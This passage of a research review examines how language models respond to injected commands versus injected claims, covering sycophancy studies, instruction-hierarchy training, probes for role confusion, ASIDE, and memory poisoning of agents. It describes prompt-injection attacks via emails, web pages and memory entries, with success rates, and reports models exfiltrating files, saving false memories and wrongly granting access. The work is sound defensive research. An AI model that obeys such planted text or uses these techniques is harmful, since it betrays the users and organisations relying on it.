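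On identical items, tuned models abandoned the true answer 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. When De Marez and colleagues compared each model under the kind of pressure that affected it most, the tuned model resisted better than its base version in 17 of 23 pairs. In five of the six exceptions, the models had at most four billion parameters. Model size doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because Han and colleagues' models had seven to eight billion parameters, large enough that tuning should have helped.

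De Marez and colleagues also separated two reasons why a model might hold out. Let S₀ be the model's preference for the true answer before any pressure:

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

S₀ is the natural log of the odds a model gives the true answer over the false one before any text is added. The added text lowers these log-odds by some amount, called the push, and the model changes its answer when the push is greater than S₀. If S₀ is 3, the model starts out favouring the true answer by about 20 to 1, so a push of 2 leaves its answer unchanged and a push of 4 reverses it. A model can therefore resist the added text because S₀ is large or because the push is small.

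Tuning mainly increased the margin, which grew by 1.10 standard deviations relative to how much each model's margins vary across questions. The corresponding improvement in resistance to the push was 0.15, which De Marez and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero after accounting for which models were in the sample.

Against injected claims, a margin protects only facts the model has already learned. A model that has never seen the supplier's account number has no preference for the true one, so S₀ is about zero and even a small push decides the answer. If these results carry over, instruction tuning makes a model harder to mislead about the capital of France but leaves it as exposed as before about account numbers and delivery dates. De Marez and colleagues didn't test such facts.

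Researchers could test the training explanation more directly, with little extra work, by reusing the sentences Du and colleagues published. If tuning favours imperatives, "Remember that London is the capital of France" should have more effect, relative to the plain statement, on a tuned model than on its base version. The main results average over wordings, so they don't show whether this happens. These imperatives only tell the model to believe something, but a null result would still count against the idea that tuning strengthens anything worded as a command.

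### When examples contradict a command

Models also learn from examples in their context, which researchers call in-context learning. A model shown several English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being asked to. Worked examples demonstrate a procedure without containing a command or a claim, so they offer another way to see how much a command affects what a model does.

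Camassa and Shiller (2026) set the two against each other in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. A user told the model to do something in every answer, such as replying "USA" or translating the question into Russian. The conversation continued with one to 50 prewritten turns in which the assistant did something else, such as replying "EU" or translating into French. The model then answered a new question itself. The experiment covered 13 models and 16 instructions, with 420 trials for each combination of model and instruction in the main tests.

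The table gives the percentage of trials in which some of these models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths. For the fixed phrases, the percentage ranged from 1% to 99% across the 13 models.

| Model | Repeat a fixed phrase | Perform a task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
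| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

After three contrary turns, only six of the 13 models still repeated the right phrase more than half the time, even though the instruction was clear, easy to follow and came from the user, who was entitled to give it. So an instruction doesn't automatically override other text. Scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction.

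Part of this is probably copying. In a follow-up with three models, an instruction to label each question "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as the fixed phrases, even though the model had to read the question to obey it. An instruction to write a few sentences on an unrelated topic was at least as robust as the tasks. Robustness seems to depend on whether the earlier replies are varied or identical. When they are identical, the model can easily predict another repetition.

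But a model can also have a reason to follow the examples. The user in these conversations keeps asking questions for up to 50 turns without complaining about the answers, which suggests that the answers are acceptable. Hermes-4 reasoned this way after 43 French translations and concluded that the request for Russian had probably been a mistake. On this reading, the examples are evidence about what the user wants, and the model is weighing an instruction against an unstated claim. This can't fully explain why models follow the examples, because in another trial Hermes-4 concluded that it should say "USA" and then wrote "EU".

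Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each of three training stages. It followed task instructions in 4% of trials after supervised training on example replies, and in 22% after preference training. With just one contrary turn, the rate rose from 30% to 94%. A final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further increase. These results give some support to the first premise, since preference training made the model more likely to follow instructions over competing text. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering also raised its score on the tasks from 57% to 92%.

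The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions when the phrase fitted its values or the facts ("The earth is round") and 6% when it didn't. So, at least in this model, obedience is more closely linked to belief than the training explanation implies.

The contrary examples were written as the assistant's own replies, where text from a web page normally can't appear. Examples in a retrieved document might have much less effect. Skill files and stored memories are more like the replies in the experiment, since an agent may treat them as a record of how it does things, but Camassa and Shiller didn't test either.

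Procedural content isn't always the most influential kind of text. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 32 models correct hints for 13 sets of questions. Some hints listed the relevant facts, and others set out the steps to a solution without the facts. The researchers scored each kind of hint by the proportion of errors it removed. Facts helped more in ten of the sets, and steps helped more in the other three, two of elementary arithmetic and one of common-sense questions. A list of relevant facts can nearly give away the answer, so these scores measure how useful correct hints are and provide little evidence about how much a wrong text influences a model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models attend to procedures and neglect statements.

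### Claims in the training data

The balance between statements and examples shifts again when a model is trained on them, which stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant helped people with broken objects but refused to give medical advice. They added statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations. They then asked the model about those body parts to see whether it would refuse, as in the conversations, or act on the statements.

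The statements had a small effect, raising the log-odds of helping by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans equate this with going from a 1% chance of helping to 3%, though an increase of 0.58 from 1% gives about 1.8%. In a second experiment, the models trained on profiles in which, say, most European teachers were men, together with statements that nearly all teachers in some other European country were women. The models then wrote profiles of teachers. The statements moved the log-odds by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 in the largest, which had over 400 times as many parameters. In these older models, examples of behaviour had a much larger effect than descriptions of it.

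But descriptions can make later examples more effective. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing invented chatbots, one of which used words beginning with vowels. The training data contained no samples of that chatbot's replies. They then trained this model and an ordinary GPT-4o on replies with more and more such words. The model trained on the descriptions picked up the habit more strongly.

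Other work found much larger effects on what models say is true. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on claims labelled as false, and the models still believed them 88.6% of the time on average. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that, when challenged, models mostly stuck to false facts they had learned from invented documents.

These results contradict Meinke and Evans's less than they seem to. Meinke and Evans tested whether a statement would change a behavior that the same training was teaching by example. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the model accepted a claim, and the label didn't teach it a different answer. A model can apparently accept a statement as fact without changing its behavior much.

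In EoBench, where models read falsehoods in context, hedging a falsehood or attributing it to someone else's belief made it less persuasive, so the models took some account of how a speaker qualified a claim. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models were trained on the claims, and even explicitly labeling a claim as false did little to stop them from adopting it. This result is also a problem for the training explanation, because if learning from text makes a model adopt even claims that the text rejects, training can't reward obedience alone.

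### How developers train models to resist commands

Hardening adds another round of training, with examples that include commands the model should not obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes one way to build these examples, which is to divide instructions from less trusted sources into those that agree with what more trusted sources want and those that don't.

For instructions that agree, the method takes a request with several parts, such as to summarise a report in French in under 100 words, and splits the parts across different levels of authority. The language might go in the system prompt and the length in the user's message. The model then learns to give the same reply as it would to the whole request.

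For instructions that don't agree, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen them. For the supplier's email, the target would be a summary that leaves out the command to change the account. That is safe, but it doesn't quite match the developers' published rules, under which an agent would treat the command as information and might tell the clerk about it. This kind of training could be one reason GPT-5.4 often ignored planted commands without comment in Guo and colleagues' tests, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

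The agreeing examples prevent the model from learning to ignore every instruction in a less trusted message. A model that did this would be immune to injection but would also ignore much of what its users wanted.

Preference training uses pairs of replies instead of a single target. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) gives a recent recipe:

1. Take an ordinary request and have a language model write further instructions, some compatible with it and some contradictory.
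2. Check that the supposed conflicts are real, and discard the rest.
3. Assign the instructions at random to levels of authority, wrapping any at the tool level in the kind of formatting that tools use.
4. Work out which instructions should win, and produce one reply that respects the ranking and one that violates it.

This gave 43,380 examples, of which 30,594 contained a conflict. Training then makes the acceptable reply more likely relative to the other. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, r(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable reply y has become since training began, and the training process reduces

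−log σ(β[r(acceptable) − r(unacceptable)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how far the model may drift from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the gap between the two replies widens. SecAlign works on pairs of this kind, with a reply to the user's request as the acceptable one and a reply to the injected command as the other.

### Whether hardening leaves claims untouched

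Both recipes teach the model to disregard injected instructions. A false account number for the supplier does not contradict any instruction, so a procedure that looks for conflicting instructions would miss it. The ordinary training examples also still reward the model for using what its tools return. Hardening might therefore weaken injected commands but leave injected claims as effective as before, though no experiment has yet tested this hypothesis properly.

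Developers have a practical reason not to simply add false claims to the training examples. They can recognise an unauthorised command from its place in the conversation and its conflict with the user's request, but a false claim can look exactly like a true one. A model that learned to ignore all claims in its tool outputs would also ignore its search results. Developers therefore have to know which claims are false and, harder still, give the model some way to tell, such as a second source or a record of where each claim came from.

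But the shape of the examples doesn't settle what a model learns from them. Training on poems taught Hewitt and colleagues' models to answer all sorts of requests, and training on chess moves taught them nothing of the kind. A model that sees thousands of hostile commands in tool outputs might learn to ignore imperatives there. It might instead learn to ignore anything that would pull it away from the user's task, or to distrust tool outputs altogether. These lessons would have different effects on four kinds of injected text:

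| What the model learns | Command to do something off-task | The same command worded as a statement | False claim relevant to the task | True claim relevant to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore imperatives in tool outputs | Works less often | No change | No change | No change |
| Ignore whatever departs from the task | Works less often | Works less often | No change | No change |
| Distrust tool outputs | Works less often | Works less often | Works less often | Works less often |

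An experiment would take one model, measure all four rates, harden it against injection, and measure them again. The claims should concern things the model can't know, such as delivery dates. Some of the claims must be true, because otherwise the hardening would seem to have worked even if the model had stopped believing its tools.

Commands should fail more often under any of these lessons, so the change in how often false claims succeed is more useful for telling the lessons apart. The comparison of StruQ and SecAlign models couldn't show that change.

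Researchers could then vary the training data. They could train one copy of the model only on hostile commands, and another on the same number of examples, half of them hostile commands and half false claims that a second source in the context contradicts. If the hypothesis is right, the two copies should resist commands about equally well, but only the second should get better at rejecting false claims. Even the second copy probably would not reject a false claim that nothing in the context contradicts, because its training would have taught it to compare sources and there would be only one. None of this requires access to a company's private models, because OLMo's developers publish its weights from successive stages of training. Camassa and Shiller used those weights to determine that preference training had made the difference.

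## What measurements inside the model show

Two models can follow the same planted command for different reasons. One may represent the text as coming from the user, while another represents it as coming from a web page and follows it anyway. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it processes the text.

### What a linear probe can establish

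Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

h is the hidden state, w is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. For instance, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that use an agent's hidden state just before it writes its first token to detect whether it has read an injected instruction.

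The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high score shows that something in the hidden states separates the two groups, but doesn't identify it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) cites scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for injection probes on new examples, and warns that a probe can detect position, length or formatting instead of the injection. If the injections in a dataset tend to come late in the conversation, a probe can score well by detecting how late the text appears. Testing on new examples from the same dataset won't reveal this, because injections tend to come late in those too.

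A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Mogford gives the example of a thermometer, which can show who is ill, although cooling it won't make them better. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can steer the model by pushing its hidden state in a chosen direction, or patch it by replacing all or part of that state with the corresponding values from a different text.

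### Tool text that registers as the user's

For each model, Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text. They put a copy of every passage in the tags for each of five roles (system, user, the model's reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only how the tags change the hidden states of the words inside them.

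They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations. One version had correct tags, and another had a tool tag around the whole conversation. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the probes assigned to the user and tool roles for user-written text.

| Model | Correct tag: user | Correct tag: tool | Tool tag: user | Tool tag: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
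| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 3.8 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 5.3 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 4.1 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the tags determined how the models represented the text, the third column would be near 0 and the fourth near 100. Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion, meaning that the models represent text as belonging to the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

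The tag has some effect, since the user score falls in every model. The table shows that style outweighs the tag along the directions these probes found, but the models might also represent the tag in ways the probes don't detect. A probe trained on user-style text under both tags might tell the two tags apart quite well.

The next experiment connected role confusion with behaviour. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed over 1,000 trials and varied the text around it, which changed how strongly the command registered as the user's. When they grouped the trials by how strongly it registered, the attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

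Some versions of the surrounding text stated where the command came from, and those statements may have affected obedience directly rather than through the user score. To check, Ye and colleagues ran a regression that included the stated source. The user score still predicted success, and they estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. At the same user score, the odds were about 2.3 times as high when the text attributed the command to the user as when it attributed it to the assistant. The surrounding text therefore seems to affect obedience partly in a way that the probe doesn't measure.

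That complicates the claim that role confusion causes the obedience. In reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors compared the argument to economists' use of instrumental variables. The argument is that the surrounding text changes the perceived role and the agent obeys more often, while the command stays the same, so the perceived role must be responsible. This holds only if the surrounding text affects obedience solely through the perceived role.

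Mogford found effects on gpt-oss-20b that went the same way as the main results, then tried to change the model's behaviour by intervening on its hidden states. These tests used 16 harmful requests and covered only planted text that the model takes for its own reasoning, not for the user's. Steering along the probe's direction had little effect, but neither did steering along a direction built to change compliance, so the method may have been too weak. Patching in states from a version that the model had refused cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Neither test shows whether the model acts on what the probe measures.

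### Whether role confusion favours commands

If a model mistakes a tool output for the user's words, it should be more likely to believe the claims in it as well as to follow the commands. Ye and colleagues found some evidence for this by planting passages that argued for complying with a harmful request. When the passages registered as the model's own reasoning, absurd arguments worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When another model paraphrased the passages so that they mostly no longer registered as reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though the arguments were the same. The experiment measured compliance rather than belief, but it is relevant to belief because the passages worked by making claims.

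When a model treats text as the user's, the effect may be similar but milder. In Han and colleagues' experiment, three of the four tuned models switched to a false answer more often when the paragraph supporting it came from the user than from the assistant. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) is about models that accept a user's statement over conflicting sensor data.

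Role confusion may still raise obedience more than belief, because obedience starts lower. Developers want models to use the information in tool outputs but not to obey the commands in them. For example, a model that recognised the supplier's email as tool output might enter Tuesday after 2% of planted commands and 50% of planted statements. If it took the email for the user's words, both figures might rise to 70%. That would be an increase of 68 points for commands and 20 for statements, but the theory gives no reason to expect models to act on commands more often than on statements.

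A model may register an injected command more strongly as the user's than an injected statement, even when both come in the same email. Users mostly ask for things, while tools mostly report them, so "Enter Tuesday as the delivery date" may sound more like a user than "The delivery is on Tuesday" does. Ye and colleagues used a single command in their 1,000 trials, so their results don't test this. Running the role probes on matched commands and statements under a tool tag would be an easy way to check. A lower user score for the statement would not necessarily make it less effective, since a model that correctly reads it as tool output may still have good reason to believe it.

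### Telling instructions from data

Role tags mark where a piece of text came from. A related question is whether the model should carry out a command or only work on it as text. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) kept the commands the same and varied what the user wanted done with them. In one prompt, the user asked the model to carry out a request to calculate a sum. In another, the user asked it to summarise a note containing the same request.

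They wrote 1,440 such prompts, some with the command in quotation marks and some without. In the hardest test, quotation marks went with one answer in training and the opposite answer in testing, so a probe that relied on them would fail. The probes still scored 0.924 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, while a classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508. So these models distinguish a command they should carry out from one they should summarise, at least when the user's own words make the difference plain. This is compatible with role confusion, because Ye and colleagues tested whether the models could tell from the tag rather than from the user's words.

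Yu and colleagues then tested whether the distinction affects what Qwen does. In pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, they patched only the part of the hidden state along the direction separating instructions from data. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while patching the rest of the hidden state changed it in 4% to 7%. In the layers they tested between 8 and 16, patching along the direction changed no choices, although a probe could already detect the distinction there.

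Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so a direction that carried only the difference between instructions and data should have had nearly the same value in both, and patching it should have had little effect. The direction evidently also carries information about which tool the model is going to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to that direction and doesn't isolate the role.

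On simulated attacks in a workplace chat, steering along the same kind of direction left the attack success rate near its starting level of 34.6%. The rate fell to 21.2% with a direction estimated by comparing runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker with runs in which it didn't. Directions that worked in one channel did little in others, so even for commands alone, these experiments found no single direction that controlled whether the model obeyed. A direction estimated by comparing instructions with data in tool outputs cut the success of attacks there from 85.2% to 15.4% but hardly affected attacks through chat or stored memories. Another, estimated by comparing trusted system text with untrusted memories, cut the success of attacks through memory from 62.4% to 18.5% but hardly affected attacks through tool outputs.

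### Building the separation in

Ordinary models represent a word in the same way at the outset whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document, and have to work out the difference from the surrounding text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this. A model's first step is to look up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. ASIDE takes the numbers for each data token in pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

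(x, y) → (−y, x)

Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The surrounding software determines which text is data, so an attacker can't change how the model receives an email by imitating a user in it.

Zverev and colleagues measured the effect with a separation score and a set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs from earlier work. The test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. None of the models in the earlier work reliably separated instructions from data.

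Zverev and colleagues trained ASIDE and ordinary versions of six models on the same 51,800 examples, none of which contained attacks. The ordinary versions also had markers around the data and a prompt explaining them. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Averaged across models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Shifting the data embeddings by a learned amount, instead of rotating them, made little difference to either attack rate.

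These results show that a clearer internal distinction between instructions and data can make a model less likely to obey planted commands, even without training on attacks. They don't show whether it affects planted claims, because the score and the benchmarks cover only instructions. ASIDE is meant to let the model process data without executing it, and using a false delivery date from an email is processing it. The rotation might therefore leave planted claims as effective as before. It might instead make the model more cautious about everything marked as data, though ordinary training examples wouldn't teach it to be.

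The separation score also fails to distinguish a model that ignores a planted sentence from one that properly treats it as data. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates the two by planting a question in a text that the model has to process. Suppose the task is to count names of a certain type, and the planted question contains one such name. A model that treats the question as data should include that name in its count, a model that ignores the question leaves the name out, and a model that obeys the question answers it. The distinction also matters for claims, because a model could become resistant to false statements by ignoring part of its input.

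### Choosing between the context and prior knowledge

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines whether a model accepts a false statement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to rely on the context or to ignore it. After training on this task, the model answered correctly under both instructions for about 90% of the statement-question pairs in one test set.

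They then patched hidden states between prompts that differed only in that instruction. The instruction took effect in layers 12 to 16, while the answers themselves appeared mostly in later layers. This suggested that the model first settles which source to use and then retrieves the answer. In layer 16 they found a single direction u, scaled to length 1, that carried the choice. To set it by hand, they removed whatever the hidden state h had along that direction and put in a fixed amount c:

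h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The prompt no longer said which source to use, but the model tended to answer London with c at 6 and Paris with c at −6. Both answers were right for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when the prompt stated the instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task, with 73% of pairs right. It also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

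This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the hidden state changed the answer. But the direction selects between two answers the model already has. The model has no answer from training for the supplier's account number, so steering it away from the context can't recover the correct one. The direction also worked better when the context stated the answer outright than when the model had to infer it.

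We also don't know how the direction affects the model's response to planted commands. If it controls how much the model relies on its context overall, setting it towards prior knowledge should make the model ignore those commands too. If it controls only which facts the model uses, the model should still obey them. Minder and colleagues leave its effect on following instructions to future work.

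Truth probes could in principle show whether a claim has changed what the model represents as true. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe classified most false facts given in a prompt as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements also works in chat format, scoring 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen3 8B. But it warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

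*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest answers could have learned to detect either. If a model is playing along with the statement about London, the probe might register the answer it is about to give rather than a belief. The paper recommends training the probe on both honest and deceptive answers where labelled examples exist, and reporting one fixed probe's scores in every condition alongside the results of probes refitted for each.

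### Whether commands and claims use different mechanisms

Nobody seems to have shown that injected instructions and injected claims work differently inside a model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares rules in the context, such as a required format, with evidence the answer should reflect, using Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All the text was legitimate, so the results are about instructions and claims in general rather than injected ones.

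For each rule or piece of evidence, researchers wrote a version with different content and recorded the difference in the model's hidden states. Adding that difference back while the model read the altered version restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence. The differences for rules lay mostly along a few directions, while those for evidence were spread across more directions.

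Chen and colleagues also blocked the contribution that the rule or evidence made through attention, the operation that carries information from one token to another. The models had always kept to the required format, but with the rule blocked they did so in less than 5% of cases. With the evidence blocked, they gave the right fact in only 10% to 17% of the cases where they had previously given it. Chen and colleagues conclude that rules and evidence share a mechanism, but that rules govern decisions about structure and selection, while evidence governs decisions about facts.

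Attention is the only operation in these models that moves information directly between tokens, so any earlier text that affects the answer has to go through it. We therefore learn little from the fact that two kinds of text both depend on attention, because they could use entirely different parts of it.

One result looks more like a real difference, though the rule failures may have been harder to correct only because the models were further from following the rules. When a model had failed to use the evidence, doubling the evidence's contribution corrected its choice of token in 43.7% of cases. When it had failed to follow a rule, even a 16-fold increase corrected none. In a typical rule failure, however, the wrong token was about two million times as probable as the right one, compared with about 20 times in a typical evidence failure.

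A convincing test of whether injected commands and injected claims work through different mechanisms would compare matched sentences. An open model would read a supplier's email containing either a command to enter Tuesday or a statement that the delivery is on Tuesday, and researchers would record the date it enters. They would then look for one change to the hidden states that makes the command fail and another that makes the statement fail, and try each change on the other sentence. Suppose both sentences work 60% of the time. If the first change cuts the command's success to 15% and leaves the statement at 60%, and the second does the reverse, the two sentences must depend on at least partly different mechanisms. If either change makes both sentences fail, both need some of the same mechanism to work.

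The researchers would need both results, because if a change stopped the command but not the statement, and no change did the opposite, the command might just be easier to disrupt. Starting with a command and a statement that are equally successful helps rule this out, but the researchers would also have to match how strongly the model favours Tuesday in each case, or they would repeat the problem with Chen and colleagues' failures. Given what Mogford found, they would need random changes of the same size as a control. They would also need to check that the agent could still enter a date when the clerk asked for one.

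The experiment would also need several wordings and channels for each type of sentence. Yu and colleagues' changes did not transfer even from commands in tool outputs to commands in memories. So if a change did not transfer from commands to statements, that would prove little unless the same change transferred between different commands.

The researchers could also add "Remember that the delivery is on Tuesday", an imperative that states a fact, and "The delivery date is to be entered as Tuesday", a statement that gives an instruction. If the change that stops "Enter Tuesday" also stops the first sentence, the mechanism probably responds to imperative wording. If it stops the second instead, the mechanism probably responds to instructions, however they are phrased.

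## What agents write to memory and later act on

An agent loses its context when a session ends, so anything it will need later has to go into long-term memory, a store outside the model. The agent, or another program that follows the conversation, writes an entry, and the memory system often shortens it or merges it with others before storing it. When a later task looks related, the system retrieves the entry and the application copies it into the model's context.

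*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory entries into facts, experiences and procedures. Facts are statements about the user or the world. Experiences are records of past tasks and their outcomes. Procedures are reusable instructions, like the skill files that some agents write for themselves.

A tentative claim can become a recorded fact as it passes through an agent's memory, and the agent may then act on it. Suppose the supplier's email says the company may move to a new bank account and gives the number. The agent saves a note that the supplier might be changing accounts. That night the memory system merges this note with older ones, and the new entry drops the uncertainty and lists the new number as the supplier's account. A month later the clerk asks the agent to make the month's payments, the system retrieves the entry, and the agent pays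 the new account.

The agent wrote an outsider's guess into its own notes as fact, though nobody had confirmed it or given an order. Those notes may sit in a more trusted channel than the email did. In the versions of the Claude and ChatGPT applications reconstructed for *Hidden in Memory*, saved memories appear in system messages.

### Getting an entry written

The wording experiment in *Hidden in Memory*, from May 2026, gave three models a tool for saving information about the user and had them read documents with planted text. The researchers chose 30 false entries, half about the user's preferences or background and half about how to configure something. They put each entry in five wordings and four layouts, which made 1,800 trials across the three models. Layout changed a model's average by less than five percentage points. Wording mattered far more, as the percentage of trials in which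 the model saved the false entry shows:

| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8 | 97.5 | 24.2 |
| Urgent or official order | 94.2 | 97.5 | 14.2 |
| Conversational request to remember | 56.7 | 72.5 | 23.3 |
| Mild note | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Indirect mention | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The indirect mention is the closest to a bare claim, because the mild note was still a very short request. On Kimi and GPT-5.4, the explicit request scored about 90 points higher than the indirect mention.

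The experiment measured whether models saved information to memory, an action that the explicit request called for and the indirect mention didn't, so the large gap between them may overstate the advantage of instructions over claims. A model could believe the indirect mention and rely on it for the rest of the conversation without ever saving it. Even "Remember that ...", which in EoBench asked only for belief, becomes an order to save when the model has a memory tool.

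A claim can enter memory without any order to save it if the agent has a standing policy of saving whatever looks useful. Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 18.3% of cases when the planted text ordered it to and 8.3% when the text presented the content as a fact. For HERMES, which has a more permissive policy, the figures were 42.7% and 64.5%. The orders and the facts had different content, so neither pair is a matched comparison. But both programs used the same model and were tested on the same benchmark, so the reversal presumably comes from how they handle memory. Whether commands or claims are more likely to enter memory therefore depends partly on what the developer has told the agent to save.

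Whether a model saves a false entry also depends on the rest of the application. *Hidden in Memory* tested each model with another company's system prompt, memory tool and document format. GPT-5.5 saved the false entry in 97% of cases in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style setup and 1% in the Gemini-style setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 36% of cases in the Claude-style setup and 77% in the ChatGPT-style one. The Claude-style prompt warns about malicious memories, which may explain part of the difference, but the planted text may also have suited one format better than the others. The setup could also explain some of the caution that Claude Haiku showed in the wording experiment.

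An obvious remedy is to let only the user authorise a save. The researchers used an automated search to write a system-prompt instruction with this rule. Against planted text about the user's preferences and beliefs, it cut GPT-5.4's rate of saving false entries from 99.4% to zero and Kimi's from 95.0% to 6.2%. A simpler instruction with the same aim left GPT-5.4's rate at 96.8%, so the wording matters here too. Against an attack adapted to defences, GPT-5.4's rate with the automatically written instruction was still only 2.6%, but Kimi's rose to 64.6%.

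With the better instruction, the models still called the memory tool in at least 98.6% of 70 cases in which users directly asked them to remember something. None of those cases included a document, and none tested whether the agent could still save useful information on its own initiative. An agent that writes to memory only on request won't record on its own that a supplier now delivers on Tuesdays, and saving such facts unprompted is much of the reason for giving it a memory.

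### How a remark becomes a fact

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short standalone statements. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied what this does to uncertain remarks, using an agent that controls access to a company's files. A fictional employee, Alice, was allowed only to view files, but the agent's memory described her as an administrator. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't reliably determine her clearance.

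Kwon first put the false claim directly into the prompt, in several wordings, without using the memory products. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted, with each percentage based on 72 decisions.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
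| Attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Falsely attributed to an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% recurs because the agents granted every request an administrator would be entitled to make and refused only those that required an owner. Their decisions depended heavily on how certain the memory sounded and hardly at all on who had supposedly said it. In a further test, all three models refused every legitimate request when a false memory understated Alice's access, so a general tendency to grant requests can't explain these results.

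Some hedges worked better than others. Four of the five models granted as much with "reportedly" as with the flat statement. Across three phrasings that signalled hearsay, Sonnet still granted an average of 37% and GPT-4o mini 54%, though GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, granted only 5%.

This matters only if memory systems remove doubt. In Kwon's main test of the products, someone mentioned in passing that Alice had become an administrator. Both mem0 and LangMem stored this as a fact in all ten trials, while a system that kept each message word for word never did. But the speaker had stated the claim outright, so the products left out who said it and had little doubt to remove.

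A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used remarks that were actually uncertain. Zep turned 11 of 12 rumours into statements of fact, but none of 12 claims containing "probably". It also removed the speaker from all 12 attributed claims. So a memory product can record hearsay as fact, but there is little evidence that products do this to every kind of hedge. In the clerk's case, such a system might keep the uncertainty in "we may change accounts" but lose it in "I hear they're changing accounts".

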